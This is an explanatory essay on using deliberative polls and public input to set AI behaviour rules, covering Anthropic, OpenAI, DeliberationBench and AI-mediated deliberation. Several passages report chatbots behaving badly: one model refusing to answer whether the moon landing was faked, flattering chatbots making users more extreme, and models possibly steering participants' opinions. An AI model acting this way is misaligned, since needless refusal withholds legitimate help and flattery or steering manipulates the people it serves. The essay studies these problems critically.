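A panel's overall judgement can stay stable even when its members change their answers, because the changes can cancel out. But on one of the divisive pairs of kidney patients, only 52.9 percent of all choices went to the more popular patient. Boerstler and colleagues warn against treating such a narrow margin as a settled preference when people change their answers so often.

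### Why a stable judgement may still be a bad one

People can repeat an answer for years because nothing challenges it. Someone who distrusts an ethnic minority and never meets its members may give the same hostile answer in every survey. Another person might give up the same prejudice after a weekend of discussion, then partly return to it among friends who still hold it.

Suppose both neighbours have a full-consideration attitude of 0.8 toward equal treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first answers 0.2 in every survey, which is 0.6 away, so appropriateness on Luskin and colleagues' measure stays at 0.4. The second goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and back to 0.4, so appropriateness rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6. The second neighbour's attitude is far less stable but ends up more appropriate.

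How long a judgement lasts doesn't show whether it is sound. If a charming expert misled the panel, for example, it would be good for the effect to fade. To find out whether a judgement is sound, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether participants can still explain the best argument against their position, or whether a panel with a different briefing reaches the same conclusion.

The open-market question in Kaposvár shows why persistence alone is weak evidence that a judgement is sound. The global financial crisis struck between the event and the follow-up, and support for an open market fell among the controls but held up among the participants. Deliberation may have given the participants reasons that were still good after the crisis, or it may have made them slower to learn from it.

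## Using deliberated public judgements to guide AI systems

Suppose a deliberative poll finds that most people want a chatbot to ask before it uses their data. Someone still has to decide whose opinions count, turn those opinions into rules or training examples, train a model, and check how it behaves. Deliberation can improve the opinions, but the developer makes most of the later decisions.

### From public opinion to a trained model

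In 2023, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the Collective Intelligence Project (which works on public input into technology) carried out the whole process with about 1,000 Americans. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes each step and the choices the researchers made.

The researchers recruited 1,002 participants who matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. AI will also affect the people they excluded, whom a deliberative poll would try to inform instead.

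The researchers let participants write their own statements about how an AI should behave, using Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's statements. They supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some that this kind of training couldn't act on, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275.

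The researchers asked participants to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any of their own. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, but they couldn't discuss the statements with each other. A deliberative poll would add a briefing, a discussion and a second vote.

Combining the votes required a formula. The researchers used software to sort participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

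Score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 98 percent of A and 70 percent of B support has 89 percent support overall and a score of 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. Another statement has 86 percent support in both groups and a score of 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would be included, even though the first has more overall support.

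Anthropic's own list of principles, which it calls a constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas, so as a practical cut-off the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained a model on this public constitution with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which an AI picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and its choices become the training feedback. They trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, so that any differences between the models would come from the principles.

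About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and maths. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

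The public model declined to give an opinion on political questions more often, so its answers were slightly less representative of Americans' political views, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. These participants wanted an impartial chatbot, so training a model on the principles they chose was different from training it to share the public's opinions.

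The last step, checking the result, was the weakest. In tests, the two models behaved differently, often in ways that matched their constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

### Rankings and criteria at OpenAI

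In a 2025 study, OpenAI asked people to judge AI responses rather than propose principles. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

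The 80 percent figure doesn't show that people would agree with the Spec if they read it. The ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec's vague passages.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But reading all the reasons by hand would be hard with many more participants.

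OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected more closely tailored political content, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that change.

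OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, though incomplete. Someone ranking four replies to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a political campaign sends a million such prompts. But a deliberative poll could have presented that risk to participants and asked them again.

These changes were to a document that a model may not follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. Training can also miss unusual situations or teach a model to do the right thing for the wrong reason. OpenAI has since released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's claims as possible, which helps with the checking that the Anthropic experiment lacked.

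Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same OpenAI study in *CoVal* to find out why people preferred one response to another. Participants had ranked responses and rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own criteria. After removing unusable material, the researchers had 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. They also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

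In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75 percent of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria as a tool for measuring models and debating values, and didn't train a new model on them.

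### Discussion without a documented change

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects never discussed the issues with each other. Participants in Meta's forums did, but there is much less public evidence that their answers changed a model. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, which announced the results of Meta's 2023 forum, governance director Broxmeyer wrote that teams were reviewing the findings because they could "help plan for future work", but named no change to any model.

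The results may have influenced decisions that Meta didn't announce. But the best-documented effects on rules and models come from projects in which participants didn't deliberate, so they don't show what deliberation adds. Researchers could test this by training one model on a panel's answers before deliberation and another on its answers after, then comparing their behaviour.

### Why ask people to deliberate first?

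Supporters of deliberation criticize the alternatives. Companies often train models on the choices of paid raters, who pick the better of two replies but may simply prefer the friendlier one. Participants in OpenAI's study similarly judged erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that deliberation does more than add up preferences because people have to reflect, justify their views to each other and perhaps change them.

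Some evidence suggests that participants become better informed. Chang and colleagues asked participants five factual questions about chatbots before and after Meta's 2023 forum. German, Spanish and American participants improved on all five, and Brazilians on four. The biggest gain was on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", where the share of correct answers rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 elsewhere. Knowing this should help people judge, for instance, which sources a chatbot ought to use, but it doesn't guarantee that they will weigh the trade-offs well.

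Supporters also think the public has a better claim than a company to make these choices. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom *Collective Constitutional AI* cites, argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and program it into machines. Developers could find these principles through a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage. Enríquez and colleagues add that people more readily accept a result they dislike when they believe the process was fair.

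That belief is easier to create among participants than among everyone else. A forum of 400 people can't give the rest of the country the experience of being heard, and many users will never learn that it took place. Enríquez and colleagues describe the usual choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They hope AI can make deliberation cheap enough to avoid this choice.

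*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) makes the more ambitious argument that powerful systems, whether governments or AIs, should aim for what people themselves want. It starts from the belief that humanity should keep and expand its ability to choose its own future. Every powerful system steers the world toward some futures and away from others, so humanity loses some of that ability if someone else chooses what all these systems aim for.

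Konya and colleagues base their definition of what people want on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described the will as the last desire or aversion before a person acts. They define a person's will as all of that person's final, deliberate preferences between possible futures. The will of humanity is everyone's wills together, which we can picture as a table with a row for each person and a column for each future. Deliberation matters because an answer given without thought may not be the person's final preference.

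People's preferences can't guide an AI system until someone chooses a rule for combining them. Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate policy A at 9 out of 10 and policy B at 6, while the other 40 rate A at 1 and B at 6. A majority prefers A, but B has the higher average rating (6 versus 5.8), so a developer could call either policy the will of the people. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they take no firm position on which rule is right, so their argument supports listening to the public more strongly than it supports any particular result.

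### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

Deliberated judgements can also serve as a standard for judging how AI influences people. Chatbots change their users' political opinions, and it is hard to say when that is harmful without first deciding which opinions are correct. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, try to avoid this problem by comparing these changes with how opinions change in deliberative polls. They think people who disagree about a policy could still agree that discussion with opponents and balanced experts is a fair way to change someone's mind.

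The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, who served as controls, chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

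On average, a participant's answer moved by 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and by 1.30 on those about chatbots. Opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals. There was no significant association among the controls, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The six models had similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

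The average party gap on these proposals narrowed by 0.31 points in the original polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Answers also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

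The results are mildly reassuring, since a chatbot that pushed people toward its maker's interests would probably not reproduce the pattern of opinion shifts in a deliberative poll. But a correlation between two sets of shifts is a weak test of good influence, because it would be perfect even if the chatbot moved opinion three times as far as deliberation did on every proposal.

A second weakness is that the comparison uses changes in opinion rather than final opinions. Suppose average support for a carbon tax rose from 5 to 7 in a poll. Some years later, the public already averages 7, and conversations with a chatbot raise this to 9. This shift matches the poll's, but it leaves people two points above where the deliberators ended.

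The shifts in opinion during the polls also reflect the particular briefing participants received, and many of the policy shifts in Dallas had faded within a year. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can choose briefing materials from a completely neutral position. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the 2019 poll, and they expect other topics to need new polls soon. A chatbot might also sometimes give users better information than a poll did, which would be a good reason for their views to move in the opposite direction from the poll.

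For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls. They recommend investigating each large difference between a model's judgements and the poll results, especially where the difference would benefit the company that made the model. Deliberative polls seem good enough for that purpose, even if some of the differences they reveal turn out not to be problems.

### What happens to people who disagree

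Critics of public input worry that minority views will be lost when developers combine the answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's experiment amounted to a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula was meant to prevent this. It protects a large group that votes differently from everyone else, but does little for small or scattered groups. If a religious minority makes up 3 percent of each voting group and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports, the score is still 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94, far above the cut-off.

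Other formulas protect minorities better. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) examines several standards, including justified representation. If 1,000 people vote to select 20 statements, this standard requires that any 50 people (1,000 ÷ 20) who all support the same statement include at least one person who supports something on the final list. Hafid and colleagues found that no selection method was best by every democratic standard.

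Better representation also creates a problem when the list has to govern a single chatbot. A report to a parliament can include opposing opinions, but a chatbot can't follow both in one reply. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria that Hitzig and colleagues collected included both presenting arguments for and against and taking a clear, one-sided stance. The shorter list kept the arguments for and against but dropped the one-sided stance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

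A deliberative poll records individual answers, so developers can see how many people disagree, and who they are, before deciding whether one rule should cover everyone. This matters because people's preferences for AI vary widely, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found among 15,000 people in five countries.

### Who controls the agenda

The developer usually chooses the participants, the topics and the rule for combining answers, and then decides which results to adopt. At OpenAI, staff from across the company approve the final changes to the Model Spec. The company also says that public input is less likely to change rules that have more authority in the Spec. Users and developers can't override the rules with the most authority, while many of the lower ones are defaults that a user can change with a simple request. The public therefore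 has the least influence over the rules that users can't change themselves.

There is a case for this arrangement because the highest rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and the law, and few people would want a survey majority to decide whether a chatbot should help someone build a bomb. But a company could use the same reasoning to reject any public judgement it finds inconvenient.

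Some of the projects reduced the developer's control. Anthropic's participants wrote most of the statements they voted on, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published their data, so outsiders can check whether the rules match the answers. A company could go further by promising in advance to adopt a panel's proposals or explain publicly why it won't. If it rejects a proposal because of a risk participants hadn't considered, it could describe the risk to them and ask again. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the people whose answers inspired them.

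### From general principles to particular replies

Even a principle that everyone supports may not settle what a chatbot should say. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so the model can never reach a fully aligned end state. Public principles also conflict. Anthropic's participants voted on each statement separately and never said, for instance, how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that these decisions need much more human input.

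Applying the principle of impartiality, for example, can involve a lot of interpretation. The public model applied it by explaining the evidence for the moon landing but avoiding opinions on politics. That distinction seems sensible, but it came from the model rather than the participants.

Laws have the same problem, and people still find them useful. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law, and includes sample replies to difficult prompts. A panel could similarly agree on a principle, read the replies a model gives when following it, and then revise the principle. The public could also choose the aims while specialists work out the detailed rules, as in *Chain of Alignment* (2024). Neither method covers every case, but both would reveal some of the misunderstandings that a vote on general statements hides.

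### Other countries and later years

A panel from one country can't represent the rest of the world. The Anthropic researchers say their constitution, which came entirely from US adults, is unlikely to reflect other publics. OpenAI recruited in 19 countries but required everyone to read English, which excluded most people in many of those countries. Konya and colleagues propose consulting the people a system affects, so local residents would guide a local government's system, and the whole world would be consulted only for systems with worldwide effects. The principle is sensible, but a popular chatbot affects people in nearly every country, so its developer would need to consult people almost everywhere.

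Public judgements also go out of date. Someone who has only used a chatbot to answer questions may think differently about one that can spend money. Konya and colleagues allow for this by defining a person's will at a particular time, which implies that developers should keep consulting the public. But new panels cost money, and developers can release new models faster than organisers can recruit a panel and write a balanced briefing. The practical answer may be to give each publicly chosen rule an expiry date, and to review it early if the technology changes in a way the panel didn't consider.

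### A worked example: personalising replies

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum considered whether chatbots should use extra data, such as a person's online activity, to personalise their replies. The table gives Chang and colleagues' figures for the share in favour of this and three related proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
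| Use data such as online activity to personalise replies | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
| Prioritise standard replies that don't rely on user data | 61% | 57% | 57% | 65% |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't informed | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |

Deliberation hardly changed opinion on using online activity, whether with or without permission. No country's average moved by more than 0.3 points out of 10. An ordinary survey would have given nearly the same answer, but it couldn't have shown that people would still give that answer after a weekend of hearing counterarguments.

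A developer could make asking for permission a universal default, since a majority in all four countries supported it. Majorities also wanted chatbots to prioritise standard replies. In Brazil, the two proposals had 83 and 61 percent support, so at least 44 percent of participants must have favoured both. They may have wanted standard replies until the user allows something else, or little personalisation even with permission. To find out, organisers would have to ask people to choose between specific designs, such as a feature that is off by default and one that is on by default.

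A universal default would also need support from panels in other regions and from a fresh panel in at least some of the same countries, and that support would need to hold under different wording. The developer should find out why a quarter of Germans opposed personalisation even with permission. Anyone who simply doesn't want it for themselves can refuse, but a request for permission won't reassure anyone who expects companies to pester people until they agree.

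Support for using the data was twice as high in Brazil as in Germany when the proposal didn't mention permission, a difference too large to be sampling error in panels of 336 and 402 people. But Brazilians liked the version with permission even more, so the difference doesn't justify switching the feature on automatically in Brazil. Setting different defaults for each country would require evidence that people in each country prefer different designs when they compare them directly, and that the difference isn't due to translation or to what each panel discussed.

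The Americans were divided, with 43 percent in favour of using the data and 38 percent against, which suggests making it a user setting. This would let both groups have what they want, as long as the choice mainly affects the person making it. Developers would need to show that users can find, understand and later change the setting. They would also need to check whether the data reveals anything about other people, such as family members who share a computer. They would still have to choose a default.

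The last row of the table is a better candidate for a universal rule. Between 64 and 79 percent of participants in each country opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user. A user setting would make little sense here, since anyone who chose not to be informed would already know. But Meta selected the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, so a developer would need panels from elsewhere before calling the rule universal.

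## Whether AI can run or replace the deliberation

Convening panels in more countries, and reconvening them whenever the technology changes, would be expensive. For an in-person event, organisers pay for travel, a venue, accommodation and moderators' training, and they may have to combine several topics in one weekend to justify the cost. Consultation can also be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates helped to redesign it, and doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years, which is longer than AI developers can wait.

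AI could reduce the cost of deliberation by moderating or preparing a discussion among people, drafting statements that a group can accept, or simulating the participants. The evidence is fairly good for moderation, mixed for drafting and poor for simulation.

### Software in place of a moderator

More than 30,000 people used Stanford's online deliberation platform between 2018 and 2025 (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*). The largest event, Meta's 2022 forum, assigned 7,863 people in 32 countries to discussion rooms.

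Most of the moderation follows simple rules. Participants click a button to join a speaking queue that everyone can see. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt to speak, which sometimes mentions the argument the group has discussed least. Participants can vote to move on to the next topic, and if they overrun the allotted time by 20 percent, the software usually moves them on anyway. AI transcribes the discussion, tracks which arguments have come up, and flags possible abuse, but human supervisors decide how to respond to the flags. Like Stanford's human moderators, the software doesn't give opinions, correct false statements or look for a consensus, so it has few ways to influence what people conclude.

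Gelauff and his co-authors built the platform, so trials involving other researchers are especially useful. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person or by ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three formats. Results were mostly the same in a trial in Nepal, where participants had more technical difficulties.

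Similar shifts suggest that a poll would get about the same answers without paying moderators, though they don't prove that the discussions were equally good. Gelauff and colleagues say, however, that they haven't been able to reproduce the friendliness that develops over coffee and shared meals. People without a quiet room or much experience with computers may also find it harder to take part.

### Talking to a chatbot first

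AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this in October 2026 with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

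Before the discussion, everyone read a neutral briefing and then did one of three randomly assigned tasks. One group spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A second group answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third watched an irrelevant video.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The score covers such things as whether people justify their views and respect counterarguments. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. The whole gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Groups whose members started on the same side did no better with the chatbot, although there were only 88 of them.

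The same AI model conducted the conversations and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards habits it had just encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

The chatbot didn't change which way opinion moved. In all three conditions, participants became about a third of a point more opposed, on a seven-point scale, to facial recognition and to Medicaid work requirements, and their views on public broadcasting hardly changed. The average participant's rating also changed by about the same amount in each condition, but at different times. During the preparation, 30 percent of the chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 17 percent of the people watching the video, who caught up during the discussion.

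Opinions within groups converged most after the chatbot conversations. During the discussion, the gap between the two members of a group who were furthest apart shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. Each reduction is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the reductions differ from one another.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but again neither person's policy positions changed. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer who adds a chatbot to a deliberative poll should expect better-argued transcripts without a change in participants' answers. It may not always hold, since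 Enríquez and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI's questions made people's positions less extreme.

### Drafting a statement the group can accept

A more ambitious use of AI is to write down what a group agrees on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this, naming it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

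Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model generates many possible group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best few. The participants then rank these themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a new set of statements that responds to their criticisms. They never talk to each other, and the round takes about 15 minutes.

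In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The comparison didn't include the round of criticism, which might have helped the human writers too. The criticism clearly helped the machine, because participants preferred its revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time.

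Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. This score can rise while opinion hardens. Suppose five people rate a proposal 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the two opponents then move to 5. The agreement score rises from 20 to 100, and the average moves from 4.2 to 5, further from the midpoint of 4. Something like this may have happened in many groups, since support for the majority position grew.

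### Objections to machine-written agreement

A deliberative poll doesn't ask people to agree, so a machine designed to find agreement changes the exercise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about. They also accept that drafting new policy statements would be an innovation in deliberative polling. As a compromise, a machine could draft proposals from what participants write, and everyone could then rate them privately.

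The Habermas Machine's voting rule is a more technical problem. Suppose three of a group's five members slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two find A unacceptable and B fine. The rule, called the Schulze method, picks A because a majority ranks it higher, although B is the better candidate for common ground. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) recommends replacing the Schulze method with a rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most.

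The 2026 review reports that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. But this depends on how well the model predicts each person's preferences, and its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The review suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

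Nobody knows whether the method works for thousands of people. A statement acceptable to all of them might be too bland to be useful, and it would be difficult to check that the machine hadn't invented some of the opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. They would also have to be honest, because someone who exaggerates an opinion might pull the statement their way. The review calls for more research on detecting and discouraging such exaggeration.

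Some critics are more concerned with what participants miss than with the quality of the text. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine's participants don't meet, so they have little chance to develop the warmer feelings toward opponents that followed the weekend in Dallas. That is a serious loss if the aim is to reduce hostility, but a smaller one if a developer only wants to know what people think.

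### Replacing the participants

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) treats limited human attention as the remaining bottleneck and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Others have tried simulating the public entirely. In September 2026, Jang and colleagues tested this approach by recreating South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori reactors.

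The researchers used six language models, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1, and created 498 simulated citizens with each. Each citizen had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who answered the poll's first survey. The researchers chose these people to match the real panel, as a group, in age, sex and initial opinions, but they didn't normally tell the models each person's opinions.

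The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a comparison condition called the "sealed monologue", the same simulated citizens produced three rounds of argument but saw only their own. If debate works by exposing people to each other's reasons, the two versions should produce different results.

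The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side who wanted to resume construction. The right-hand column gives the lowest and highest results from the six models.

| Stage | Real panel | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After debate | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |
| After monologue instead of debate | – | 27.9 to 48.6 |

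Starting opinions in five of the six simulations differed significantly from the real panel's. Reading the summaries reduced support for the reactors in five of the six, by up to 28 points, and the debates shifted support by up to 18 points. The real panel's opinion barely changed at either stage. In the end, the real panel favoured resuming construction, while all six simulations favoured halting it.

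The debates and monologues ended within 9 points of each other for every model, so much of the change had little to do with what other simulated citizens said. But it mattered a great deal who an argument was attributed to. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent changed sides. Fewer changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source.

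The models had learned how the real poll turned out, but giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring any of them more than 2 points closer to the real result. Giving them each person's original answer did help, mostly because they then kept to that answer. A developer would have to survey real people to get those answers, which removes much of the saving.

The test has limits. It described each person with only five facts, and the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so other settings might do better. But simulated debates can look convincing even when nobody changes sides. In a related experiment, these debates scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as debates in which people did change sides. A developer therefore couldn't tell from a thoughtful transcript that the simulation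 had got the public wrong.

### Steering by the model

A model that talks to participants could influence their answers, deliberately or not. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written messages changed policy attitudes as much as human-written messages did. Flattery is harder to notice. Chatbots that agreed with users made them more extreme and more certain, but the users considered those chatbots unbiased. Asking participants whether the moderator was fair, as the Dallas organisers did, would therefore be a weak check on an AI.

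Experiments on deliberation itself are more encouraging. Li and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot steered people, and the 2026 review reports no link between bias in the Habermas Machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. But both systems were designed to be neutral, and an ordinary commercial chatbot might behave differently.

Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI help optional, offering several suggestions rather than one, and having people approve what the AI writes. A more convincing safeguard is to randomly assign some groups to deliberate without AI and compare the results. DeliberationBench could reveal some kinds of steering too, but only on topics that a deliberative poll has already covered.

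### Minority views in summaries

If thousands of people explain their views in writing, someone has to summarise them, and AI is the obvious choice. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well it does this. The study collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and evaluated summaries by 18 language models. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then judged how well a summary represented them and how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy it was.

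The models consistently under-represented minority views. Using another general-purpose AI to check the summaries wouldn't solve this, because the AI judges' ratings correlated only weakly with people's, never above 0.4 on any measure. The researchers instead trained a small model on the human ratings. Its overall correlation with people's judgements was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. It still misses much of what people objected to, and detecting bad summaries doesn't by itself improve them.

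A deliberative poll is less exposed to this problem, because the questionnaire counts everyone's answer whether or not a summary mentions it. The risk returns if a developer trains a model on a summary of people's reasons. The developer would reduce that risk by publishing the original comments beside the summary and asking people in the minority whether they recognise their views in it.

### Training a model on its own opinions

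Suppose a developer has a model write the briefing, summarise the discussion and turn the summary into rules, and then trains the next model on those rules. Any opinion the first model added would look like the public's. This circularity is worst when the participants are simulated, because all the opinions then come from a model.

In experiments by Jang and colleagues, simulated Korean citizens debated seven policy questions, starting with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of the seven, the groups ended up in similar places wherever they had started, usually on the side most of the simulated citizens had favoured before any debate. Real Koreans' opinions lay outside the range of these endpoints on five questions. Training a model on such debates would mostly reinforce what a model already tended to say.

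Using another company's model would help only if its opinions differed. In the Shin-Kori test, models from four developers all ended on the same wrong side. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider, rather than to predict what people will conclude. Organisers could, for example, look for arguments their briefing had missed. However, the researchers haven't tested whether the simulated arguments cover the range real people would raise. People would still need to approve the briefing and record the final judgements.

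A developer can also shape the outcome before any model is involved. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in decisions about AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions. They called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

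### People who would rather not join

AI moderation may put some people off before they have tried it. In a February 2025 experiment for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberative forum, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and randomly told them that either a person or an AI would do each one. People's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when the tasks were assigned to an AI, and their rating of the forum's quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are fairly small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

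Respondents were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, the tasks where many researchers think it would help most. They minded AI fact-checking much less. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI, or who readily attributed human qualities to it, showed little or no reluctance.

This is a particular problem for a forum about AI, because the people most worried about AI are the most likely to stay away. A panel without them could seem more comfortable with AI than the public is. Matching the panel to the population by age and education wouldn't correct this, since the reluctance doesn't vary with either.

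However, the Germans were responding to a description and, as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes, never judged anything an AI had produced, unlike the Habermas Machine's participants. Experience might win some of them over, but they would first have to agree to take part. Tessler and colleagues' review recommends explaining how the system works, publishing comparisons with human mediators, and letting participants correct how it represents their views. Organisers could also offer groups with human moderators. A deliberative poll's first survey includes people who later decline to attend, so organisers could use it to ask about AI and check whether sceptics were more likely to decline.
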